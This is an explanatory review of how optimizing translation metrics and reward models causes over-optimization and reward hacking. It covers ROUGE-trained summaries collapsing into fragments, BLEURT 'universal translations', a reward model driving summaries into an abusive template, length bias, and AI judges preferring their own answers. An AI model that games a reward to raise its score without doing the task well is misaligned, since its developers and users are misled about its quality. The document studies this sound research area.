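Because of regression to the mean, selecting the translation with the highest score improves quality less than it improves the score. Under these assumptions, though, the expected gain in quality keeps growing with the number of candidates, to 1.25 standard deviations for the best of 100 translations and 1.62 for the best of 1,000. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain over-optimization, in which quality falls as the score rises.

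### How a search finds the metric's mistakes

Now give the same metric a rare flaw. One output in 10,000 is gibberish, with a quality 5 standard deviations below average, but the metric scores it 6 standard deviations above. A test set of 1,000 outputs would contain no such gibberish 90% of the time, so the flaw would probably not affect the measured correlation at all. Selection finds it anyway:

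| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Average quality if there were no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.54 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.50 | 0.99 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 5.21 | −2.45 | 1.93 |

Quality peaks at a few hundred candidates and then falls sharply, while the score keeps rising. Training can make quality fall sooner. When a flawed output receives a high reward during training, the algorithm makes similar outputs more probable, so the next round of samples contains more of them. A kind of output that appeared once in 10,000 samples at the start can become the system's usual output.

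These are two forms of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call regression to the mean the regressional form. In the extremal form, optimization produces outputs so unusual that the relationship measured on ordinary outputs no longer holds, as with the gibberish.

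They also describe a causal and an adversarial form. In the causal form, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. For instance, people may prefer longer summaries because they contain more information, but a system can learn to write more words without adding information. In the adversarial form, someone who knows what the measure is, such as a team that wants to win a competition, optimizes for it to serve their own goals.

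Regressional and extremal losses need different remedies. A metric that correlates better with human ratings on ordinary outputs reduces the regressional loss, but it may not reduce the extremal loss, because ordinary outputs contain almost no examples of what the optimizer will find. The only direct test is to have people rate the optimized outputs.

### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Reinforcement learning lets developers train a system directly on a metric. The system writes translations or summaries of training texts, the metric scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected.

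Google tried this on the neural system that replaced its phrase-based translator. Wu, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained the system on human translations by likelihood. They then added a reward based on shared word sequences, similar to BLEU but better suited to single sentences, and kept likelihood as part of the objective. For English–French, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters' average score on 500 sentences, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44.

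Wu and colleagues offered three explanations: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. The second is quite plausible, because the gain was 0.81, far below the WMT25 threshold of 3.0 for a difference that raters would probably notice. The experiment therefore shows that the higher BLEU had no visible benefit, but it does not show that it did any harm. Google left reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data because of this result.

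The harm was clearer in summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one model on likelihood, one on ROUGE-L alone, and one on a mixture of the two. For each model, five people rated each of 100 summaries on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training objective | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
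| ROUGE-L | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-L by a wide margin and the worst human ratings on both scales. Its summaries tended to break into fragments of a few words towards the end. These fragments can still match the reference, and ROUGE doesn't require complete sentences.

Readers rated the mixed model highest, though, so the reward was useful when combined with likelihood training. Likelihood training penalizes text that no person would write, which kept the model from producing the fragments while the ROUGE reward improved its choice of content. A developer who looked only at ROUGE would have released the model that readers rated lowest of the three.

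### ROUGE against a learned preference model

If ROUGE measures the wrong thing, a score learned from people's choices should be a better target. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), collecting about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and training a reward model on them.

For a fair comparison of the two targets, one system wrote N summaries of each post, and the highest-scoring one was selected, using either ROUGE or the reward model as the score. People then compared the selected summaries with human-written ones. As N grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference, than selection by the reward model.

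ROUGE also became less informative as the systems improved. It agreed with human judgments about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from systems trained only on human-written summaries, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, on pairs from the system trained on human preferences. On the latter pairs, the language model's own log-probability also fell to 50% or below, while the reward model reached 62%. That is not very high, and the reward model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of comparison and the system had already learned to write summaries that it scored highly.

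The learned score could be over-optimized as well. Stiennon and colleagues trained several systems against an early version of their reward model, letting each move a different distance from the starting model. Small movements produced summaries that people liked better. As the distance grew, the predicted preference kept rising but the real preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

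The most heavily optimized system used a single template to summarize unrelated posts. Each summary said that somebody "stubbornly" postpones something for stated reasons, followed this with a row of question marks, and ended with a misspelled, abusive plea for a change of policy. No rater had approved of anything like this. The reward model's training data contained no such text, so its high scores were extrapolation, and training the system to maximize those scores steered it toward text that the reward model overrated. How quickly this happens with larger reward models and more data is a question for research on reward models in general.

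### Trained translation metrics as rewards

Translation researchers found the same weakness in metrics that had looked much better than BLEU. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained systems on a range of metrics to see what each would lead them to write. BLEURT is a metric trained on human ratings that compares a translation with a reference. They used minimum risk training, which samples several translations y of a source x and adjusts the model to reduce

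risk = −Σ Q(y | x) × metric(y, reference)

where Q is the model's probability for each sampled translation, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The risk falls when the model gives more probability to the translations that score well.

Some systems trained on BLEURT learned a universal translation, a fixed piece of text that scored well whatever the source sentence was. BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities as its score, had the same defect. Yan and colleagues trace the problem partly to biases in the metrics' training data and partly to how the metrics work. Adding word-level constraints made the metrics more robust and improved the resulting translations.

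A correlation computed on ordinary translations could never have revealed the universal translation failure. No normal system gives the same translation for every source sentence, so WMT's test data has no such outputs. This is a reason to use optimization as a separate test of a metric. A developer can train a small system against a new metric and read its output.

Quality estimators are attractive as rewards because they need no reference translations, so a developer can train on any text in the source language. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He et al., 2024) found that the reward rose while translation quality declined. The estimator had given high scores to some translations that were in the wrong language or far too long or too short, and training made such translations more common. Detecting these errors with simple rules and subtracting a penalty from the reward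 fixed most of the problem. Training then produced consistent improvements, which He and colleagues confirmed with human comparisons.

Direct quality optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, also succeeded. It trains a translation system to favor translations that score higher on a quality estimator, which replaces human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed the gains, and translations improved even in languages left out of the training. The improvement in those languages is hard to explain as exploitation of the metric's quirks in particular languages, and suggests that the system learned something general about what makes a translation good.

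Penalties only cover failures that somebody has anticipated. *Mending the Holes* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, in multilingual translation. Some suspected flaws in metrics turn out not to exist. WMT's organizers worried that systems could get high scores from CometKiwi-XL, a quality estimator that isn't told the target language, by copying the source text. When Kocmi and colleagues tested this, copies of the source averaged 0.23 and the human references 0.55, and the score fell as more of the source was copied. Training a system on this metric would therefore do little to encourage copying.

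### Decoding with a metric

A developer can also optimize a metric without any training, when the system chooses its output. The simplest way is to sample many translations and keep the one that a quality estimator scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, makes it possible to use a reference-based metric when there is no reference. It treats the system's own samples as substitute references and picks the translation with the highest average score against them:

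choice = the candidate y with the highest (1/n) × Σ metric(y, yⱼ)

Suppose MBR is choosing among three candidates, A, B and C. A and B are similar and score 0.8 against each other, A and C score 0.3, and B and C score 0.4. Excluding self-comparisons, the averages are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C, so MBR chooses B. The method favors a translation that agrees with most of the others because the samples are assumed to represent what is plausible under the model. It takes a lot of computation, since 100 candidates require 9,900 comparisons.

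*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier, Tan and Liang, 2022) compared MBR with beam search, the standard way to search for a highly probable translation. Professional raters found MBR with BLEURT significantly better, although its translations had lower probability under the model and lower BLEU scores. A developer relying on BLEU would therefore have rejected the change, while one relying on BLEURT would have accepted it but overestimated the benefit, because the method had chosen translations for their BLEURT scores.

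*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used the same method to look for flaws in COMET. COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, so MBR decoding with COMET let such errors through. Training the metric on artificial examples of these errors did not fully fix the problem. A wrong digit barely changes the text of a sentence, but it can matter more to a reader than an awkward phrase.

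Decoding with one metric and evaluating with another does not always prevent inflated scores. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found that neural metrics overestimated translations, compared with human ratings, whether the translations were chosen with the same metric or a different neural one. Many of these metrics start from similar language models and are trained on the same WMT ratings, so they share some of their errors. Combining several metrics during decoding helped, and people preferred the resulting translations to those chosen with a single metric.

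*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro, Rei and Martins, 2025) shows that the same problem can arise earlier in development. Metrics become less reliable when developers have used the same or a related metric to filter training data, even if nobody optimized the system for it directly. The paper proposes adjusting the metric's scores for this interference. On WMT24 data, the adjusted scores ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. The adjustment doesn't improve a system that has already learned from a biased score.

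Using metrics in this way is now routine. Eleven teams at WMT25 reported using MBR and nine reported using quality estimation, according to Kocmi and colleagues.

### The case of Shy-hunyuan-MT

The best-documented example of a gap between automatic and human rankings is Shy-hunyuan-MT, Tencent's entry at WMT25. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model, first on human and machine translations and then with reinforcement learning. The reward mainly combined scores from XCOMET-XXL, a large trained metric in the COMET family, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model given prompts adapted from GEMBA. It also included overlap with the reference in specialist terms and other key words, which the team expected XCOMET to miss.

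The last part was a penalty for repetition, because late in training the models tended to repeat themselves, which could make training collapse. This is an example of over-optimization in a commercial project. The team caught it because repetition is easy to see and to detect automatically.

The organizers' automatic ranking averaged five scores for most language pairs: XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL, and GEMBA prompts to GPT-4.1 and Command A. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of the metric in Tencent's reward, and both GEMBA scores use the same kind of prompt as Tencent's other main reward. Tencent had also filtered training data with a version of CometKiwi. Only MetricX was not closely related to a metric used in the process that the technical report describes. The organizers had included GEMBA partly to limit the advantage of systems that choose their outputs with metrics, but the *Preliminary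 Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledges that some teams had used GEMBA as a reward.

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Tencent's report, published two months before the human results, states that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 pairs. In English–Japanese, human raters later placed Shy-hunyuan-MT no higher than eighth. They gave it 79.9 out of 100 and the general-purpose model Mistral Medium 84.8. Mistral Medium had scored lower on all five automatic metrics, so combining them did not correct the error.

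The largest gap was in Egyptian Arabic, where people gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100. MetricX scores below are predicted penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 77.0 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.265 | 0.267 | 0.388 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.534 | 0.552 | 0.658 |
| MetricX-24 | −7.8 | −7.6 | −5.7 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 75.0 |
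| GEMBA with Command A | 78.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead. Its lead on MetricX fits the finding by Kovacs and colleagues that optimizing for one neural metric also inflates others. The two prompted judges put it behind, and their prompts named the target language, which may be why. Even so, neither judge treated its translations as close to worthless. (GPT-4.1 may also have favored its own translations, but it scored Gemini's slightly higher.)

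Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian Arabic, and raters punished this severely, so a score of 3.2 doesn't mean that the text was gibberish. Training on metrics wasn't necessary for this failure. The commercial translation service that WMT lists as ONLINE-B scored 1.7, and Aya Expanse 8B, a general-purpose model, scored 2.0. The rewards used to train Tencent's model probably didn't strongly favor Egyptian Arabic, and the automatic ranking probably couldn't detect the mistake because it relied on similar scores.

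The results for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data, also complicate this account. The organizers had no metrics they trusted for either language, so they used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. In Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked low on chrF++, and human raters put it last of the 19 entries they rated, with a score of 1.7. In Maasai, it ranked first on chrF++ and sixth with human raters. Tencent's report mentions no reward based on chrF++, so the Maasai difference is more likely an ordinary error of the metric than a result of training on it. The raters also gave every Maasai translation, including the human one, less than 10 points out of 100, so their ranking is weak evidence for any conclusion.

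### How good was it, according to people?

Shy-hunyuan-MT's human ranks look poor mainly in comparison with its automatic ranks. For English–Italian and English–Korean, raters could not reliably separate it from the best systems. In five more pairs, including English–Russian, English–Chinese and English–Czech, its rank range began at second place. It was the best of the smaller, openly available models in ten pairs. WMT (2026) recommended it to the next year's teams as a starting point and provided a tutorial.

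A close reading of the Serbian translations also supports this view. Kocmi and colleagues report that a researcher with translation experience marked errors and especially idiomatic passages in nine versions of 40 documents. Of the 15 error-free translations, seven were by Gemini 2.5 Pro, five by Shy-hunyuan-MT and three by human translators. About 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations were in passages marked as idiomatic, compared with roughly 1% or less for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. This is one person's judgment, but it's evidence against the idea that training on metrics had made Shy-hunyuan-MT's prose stiff or literal.

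These results don't show how much the metric rewards helped or hurt, because people didn't rate a version of the system trained without them. Command A offers a closer comparison. The organizers ran the ordinary model, and the competition also included CommandA-WMT, an adapted version that used preference training and MBR. The adapted version did better in the automatic ranking in all eight language pairs where people rated both. People gave it higher scores in six of the eight, by as much as 6.2 points for English–Czech. They scored it slightly lower for Czech–German and much lower for Egyptian Arabic, where it got 34.6 and the ordinary model got 74.0.

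Optimization helped in most languages but did great damage in one, while the automatic ranking showed improvement in all of them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two versions differed in several ways, and some pairs have close scores. But it suggests that training on metrics can help on average and still do great damage in the worst case.

Other entries show that a system can use metrics to choose its output and still rank well with people. Human evaluators ranked Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model that used both MBR and quality estimation this way, first for English–Chinese, 0.2 points ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT. Its automatic ranking was lower. The method alone doesn't determine the size of the gap, and a team that uses metrics moderately, or uses ones unlike those in the evaluation, may show no gap.

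### What tuned systems do to the metrics themselves

Optimizing systems for a metric also distorts evaluations of the metric itself. If several systems in a test were trained on COMET, COMET will overrate them, and its measured agreement with human judgments will fall. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the WMT25 systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, soft pairwise accuracy rose for COMET-22 and at least one other metric.

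| Metric | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| UvA-MT (likelihood) | 0.466 | 0.374 |

chrF hardly changed. Few developers now train on chrF, so its errors don't line up with the habits of current systems. This is an odd kind of advantage, since it comes from neglect and would probably disappear if chrF became a popular reward. UvA-MT's agreement fell, so tuned systems can't be the excuse for the poor showing of likelihood as a metric.

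The translation-only sentinel, which developers have no reason to use as a reward, changed the most. It was trained on the same human ratings as many other metrics. Its improvement suggests that the tuned systems had learned to produce text that generally looks like a highly rated translation, regardless of the source. That would raise their scores on every metric trained on such ratings.

Part of the change may have another explanation. The remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, so removing the tuned ones also made the group more uniform. Similar systems have been easier for some metrics to compare since the early days of BLEU. Still, the COMET family gained while chrF and the prompted judges did not change, which suggests that tuning was the main cause.

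Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. A metric's ranking among other metrics can also change once developers start optimizing for it. Tencent had used XCOMET-XXL as a reward, and in the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, that metric reached a system-level agreement of 0.822, behind COMET-22 and chrF. Nobody has published how much of that gap comes from systems trained on XCOMET-XXL.

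Tencent now reports its progress mainly with TransRubric, its prompted judge, and describes the judge as a guide for developing models as well as a measure of them. This risks the same problem, and comparing its scores with a second judge's gives a rough check. On WMT26 texts, Tencent's largest model improved on its predecessor by 12.6 points under TransRubric and 5.7 under GEMBA. Most of this difference arises because TransRubric spreads scores more widely, as it also does for two models from other companies: Kimi-K3.1-Pro leads Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12.7 points under TransRubric and 7.2 under GEMBA. The check can't detect errors that both judges share, and two language models scoring the same translation may well share some.

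## Reward models and AI judges as proxies for human preference

A reward model scores chatbot answers much as COMET scores translations. Developers train both on human ratings of past outputs and then use them to score new ones, but both can fail on text unlike the outputs that were rated. Reward models have the harder task because they usually have only the user's request to judge an answer against, while a translation metric can compare an output with the source text and often a reference. Developers also use reward models mainly as training targets, where errors matter most.

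In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed that too much optimization against a reward model makes summaries worse. They could not give a general rule for how much is too much, because they needed new human ratings to measure quality at each level of optimization.

### A formula for over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They had trained this "gold" model on human comparisons, and they treated its scores as the truth. It labeled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the winner. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model against each of them. Because the gold model could score any number of responses cheaply, they could track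 "true" quality throughout optimization.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as a KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

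best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors overtake the improvement.

For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, with a gain of 1. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 candidates, but the gain rises only to 1.25. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

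Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted worse.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between α and the slope of the reward model's own score to regression to the mean, and most of β to unusual outputs that the reward model overrates. β fell smoothly as the number of reward model parameters grew, so on this reading larger reward models make fewer errors on unusual outputs. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size.

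More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect on it.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL safety limit that works for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

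The design's main weakness is the gold model. It has the same architecture as the models trained on its labels, so they may all share errors that a person would notice. Later gold models are also imperfect. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of held-out preferences. The design also can't detect when human raters choose the worse answer, because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

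### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and raters have made M comparisons, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ × √(2 × min{KL, log M})

This leaves out a term for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The formula resembles the one for the expected maximum of M random draws from a normal distribution, which also grows with √(2 log M). A reward model can't reliably identify a response better than the best its data could have revealed, so beyond a KL divergence of about log M, further optimization mostly risks exploiting its errors.

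Aouad and colleagues tested how the formula depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but under either one the ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. Under the formula, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

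A distance from the starting model that is safe for one language model may be unsafe for another. Gao and colleagues found that quality peaked at almost the same distance, measured by KL divergence, in models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports less regular behavior when training rewards variety instead of penalizing distance. A model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimized at distances that did not cause immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

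Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that if α and β stay the same each time, dividing the process into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments that fit this pattern. Retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round brought a smaller gain.

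Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The change in a response's log-probability acts as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar methods, often before training had gone through the data once. A likely reason is that the comparisons cover only the responses that raters saw, so no comparison penalizes a shift of probability to other responses.

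### Does accuracy on a benchmark predict the trained model?

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs, the same pairwise accuracy that translation researchers use at the segment level. But developers need to know how good a language model will be after training on the reward model's scores.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, first considered a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Accuracy would then determine how much of any gain in the score is real. The share works out to

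sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

or half of the gain at an accuracy of 75% and about a fifth at 65%. Real reward models did not follow this curve closely. Some with similar accuracy showed almost no over-optimization, while others led to a clear fall in quality.

Four experiments have compared reward models' accuracy with results more directly. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each model in turn as the gold standard for the others. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model must usually pick the one good response out of four, and compared reward models' scores on it with results on tasks such as math, coding and factual questions.

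In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, each on the choices of a different leading reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with a gold model.

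| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with best-of-n results | Correlation of accuracy with training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for training | 0.87 | Little relation among decent models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Not tested | Up to 0.80 for accuracy on human votes, negative for the first RewardBench |
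| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts training results. This makes sense because best-of-n only chooses among responses from the original language model, while training keeps changing the responses that the reward model has to score.

High correlations are easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality, as is also true of translation systems. Wen and colleagues included reward models they had deliberately damaged, and Malik and colleagues covered a wide range of quality, but Frick and colleagues compared only strong, popular models. Their correlation of 0.80 is also imprecise because it is based on only nine models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. It was also the best result among the many measures they tried.

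Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy matters up to a point. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on their benchmark produced similarly good language models. But some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had a different base model from the language model being trained. A leaderboard can't show this because it gives each reward model a single score, regardless of which language model it will train.

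Frick and colleagues also tested the equivalent of system-level agreement by checking how well each reward model ranked 20 chatbots. Ranking performance had almost no correlation with the quality of the language models trained on the reward model's choices, while accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor. Training uses scores for single responses, so errors that cancel out in a chatbot's average can still distort training. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt predicted quality better than its average performance did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any category.

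In the Chatbot Arena votes, four of the nine trained models ranked slightly below the original Llama model, including the one trained with by far the largest reward model. The differences were within the margin of error, but those four reward models brought no visible benefit. *R-Align* (2026) reports a more severe failure with one of two AI judges that had comparable benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in training with either judge, but one of the resulting models kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed.

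### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between their scores. If one reward model scores three likely responses 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, both rank the responses in the same order, but the differences that drive training are 50 times larger with the second.

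Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth at least doubles this minimum time. Multiplying every score by a constant would fix the example above, but not a reward model that separates only responses the language model almost never writes. The variance also depends on the language model, so the best reward model for one can be a poor choice for another. In best-of-n sampling none of this matters, because only the order counts, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

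To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model with several reward models on the same scale. One was perfectly accurate by construction but had a low variance of 0.11. Others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. True quality improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. Early in training, some imperfect reward models worked better than the gold reward model.

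This advantage is temporary. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped producing gains sooner, and true quality could fall. After one pass through the data, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance alone and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a few reward models, one of them artificial, but they are consistent with the theory that both properties matter.

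Shang and colleagues show that some of a reward model's ranking errors can help training. In reinforcement learning, the push toward a response depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward is above average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The push toward the mediocre response is initially about 90 times as strong as the push toward the best one, and the model can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training reaches the best one sooner.

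One measure of accuracy ignores ranking errors when the rejected responses score below the language model's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. No current benchmark can replace a trial training run followed by human ratings of the result.

### Length, position and self-preference

The best-known bias of reward models is toward long answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that scores answers only by length. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming problems. A reward model that relied heavily on length would often reward incorrect code.

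Reward models' bias toward longer answers can affect training directly. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on reasoning models, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward largely by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a math competition was about 3% higher. This supports the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

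The order in which an AI judge sees two answers can also change its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues presented pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. The answers were similar by design, so the effect should be smaller when one is clearly better. Developers can reduce this bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have this bias.

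Zheng and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish self-preference. These judges are several generations old, so the gaps may differ in current models, but the TransRubric rankings show that self-preference is still a concern.

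### Assertive wording and human raters

Better training on human preferences can't remove the raters' own biases. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowd workers to rate answers overall and to mark specific kinds of error. The workers gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall ratings. The researchers then prompted language models to write more or less assertively, and compared the workers' error marks with more careful annotations. The workers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

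A reward model that imitated these raters perfectly would reward misplaced confidence, and a benchmark based on similar ratings would count that preference as correct. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. The remedy is to change how people rate. Raters who must check each claim against a source, as MQM raters check a translation, have less reason to rely on tone.

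Frick and colleagues offer some support for also testing reward models on problems with verifiable answers. When they adjusted the Chatbot Arena results for style, reward models' accuracy on these problems predicted the trained models' quality as well as before, while their accuracy on human votes became a slightly worse predictor.

### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

Chang and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU with high-quality references agreed with human preferences on general chatbot requests about as well as strong reward models did. They then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, focusing on difficult instructions. Across four benchmarks and three starting models, the results were competitive with those from training on a reward model. Human raters judged the two methods' answers to be similar in quality, and the answers from BLEU training were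 better grounded in fact.

References can make a weak metric useful because they supply information the metric lacks. BLEU can't check whether a claim about tax law is true, but an answer that shares many names, numbers and phrases with a correct one is more likely to be correct. Without a reference, a reward model has to judge the claim from what it learned in training. References also helped at WMT25, where COMET-22, which uses them, outperformed the reference-free COMETKiwi.

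Over-optimization also has a different effect when the metric uses a reference. The reference itself gets the highest possible BLEU score, so maximizing BLEU produces a good answer if the reference is good. Nobody knows what text would get the highest score from a reward model, and it may be gibberish. BLEU still gives high scores to near-copies of the reference with a crucial word changed, but the language model has no access to the reference while it writes, so it can't easily produce such a near-copy unless it can already get most of the answer right.

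The BLEUBERI result does not show that word overlap is a good reward in general, since ROUGE failed as a reward for summaries when it had worse references. The method resembles imitating the people or models that wrote the references, so it offers little help when the system is already better than they are. It also suits requests with a fairly predictable good answer better than requests for a poem, where two excellent responses may share hardly any phrases.

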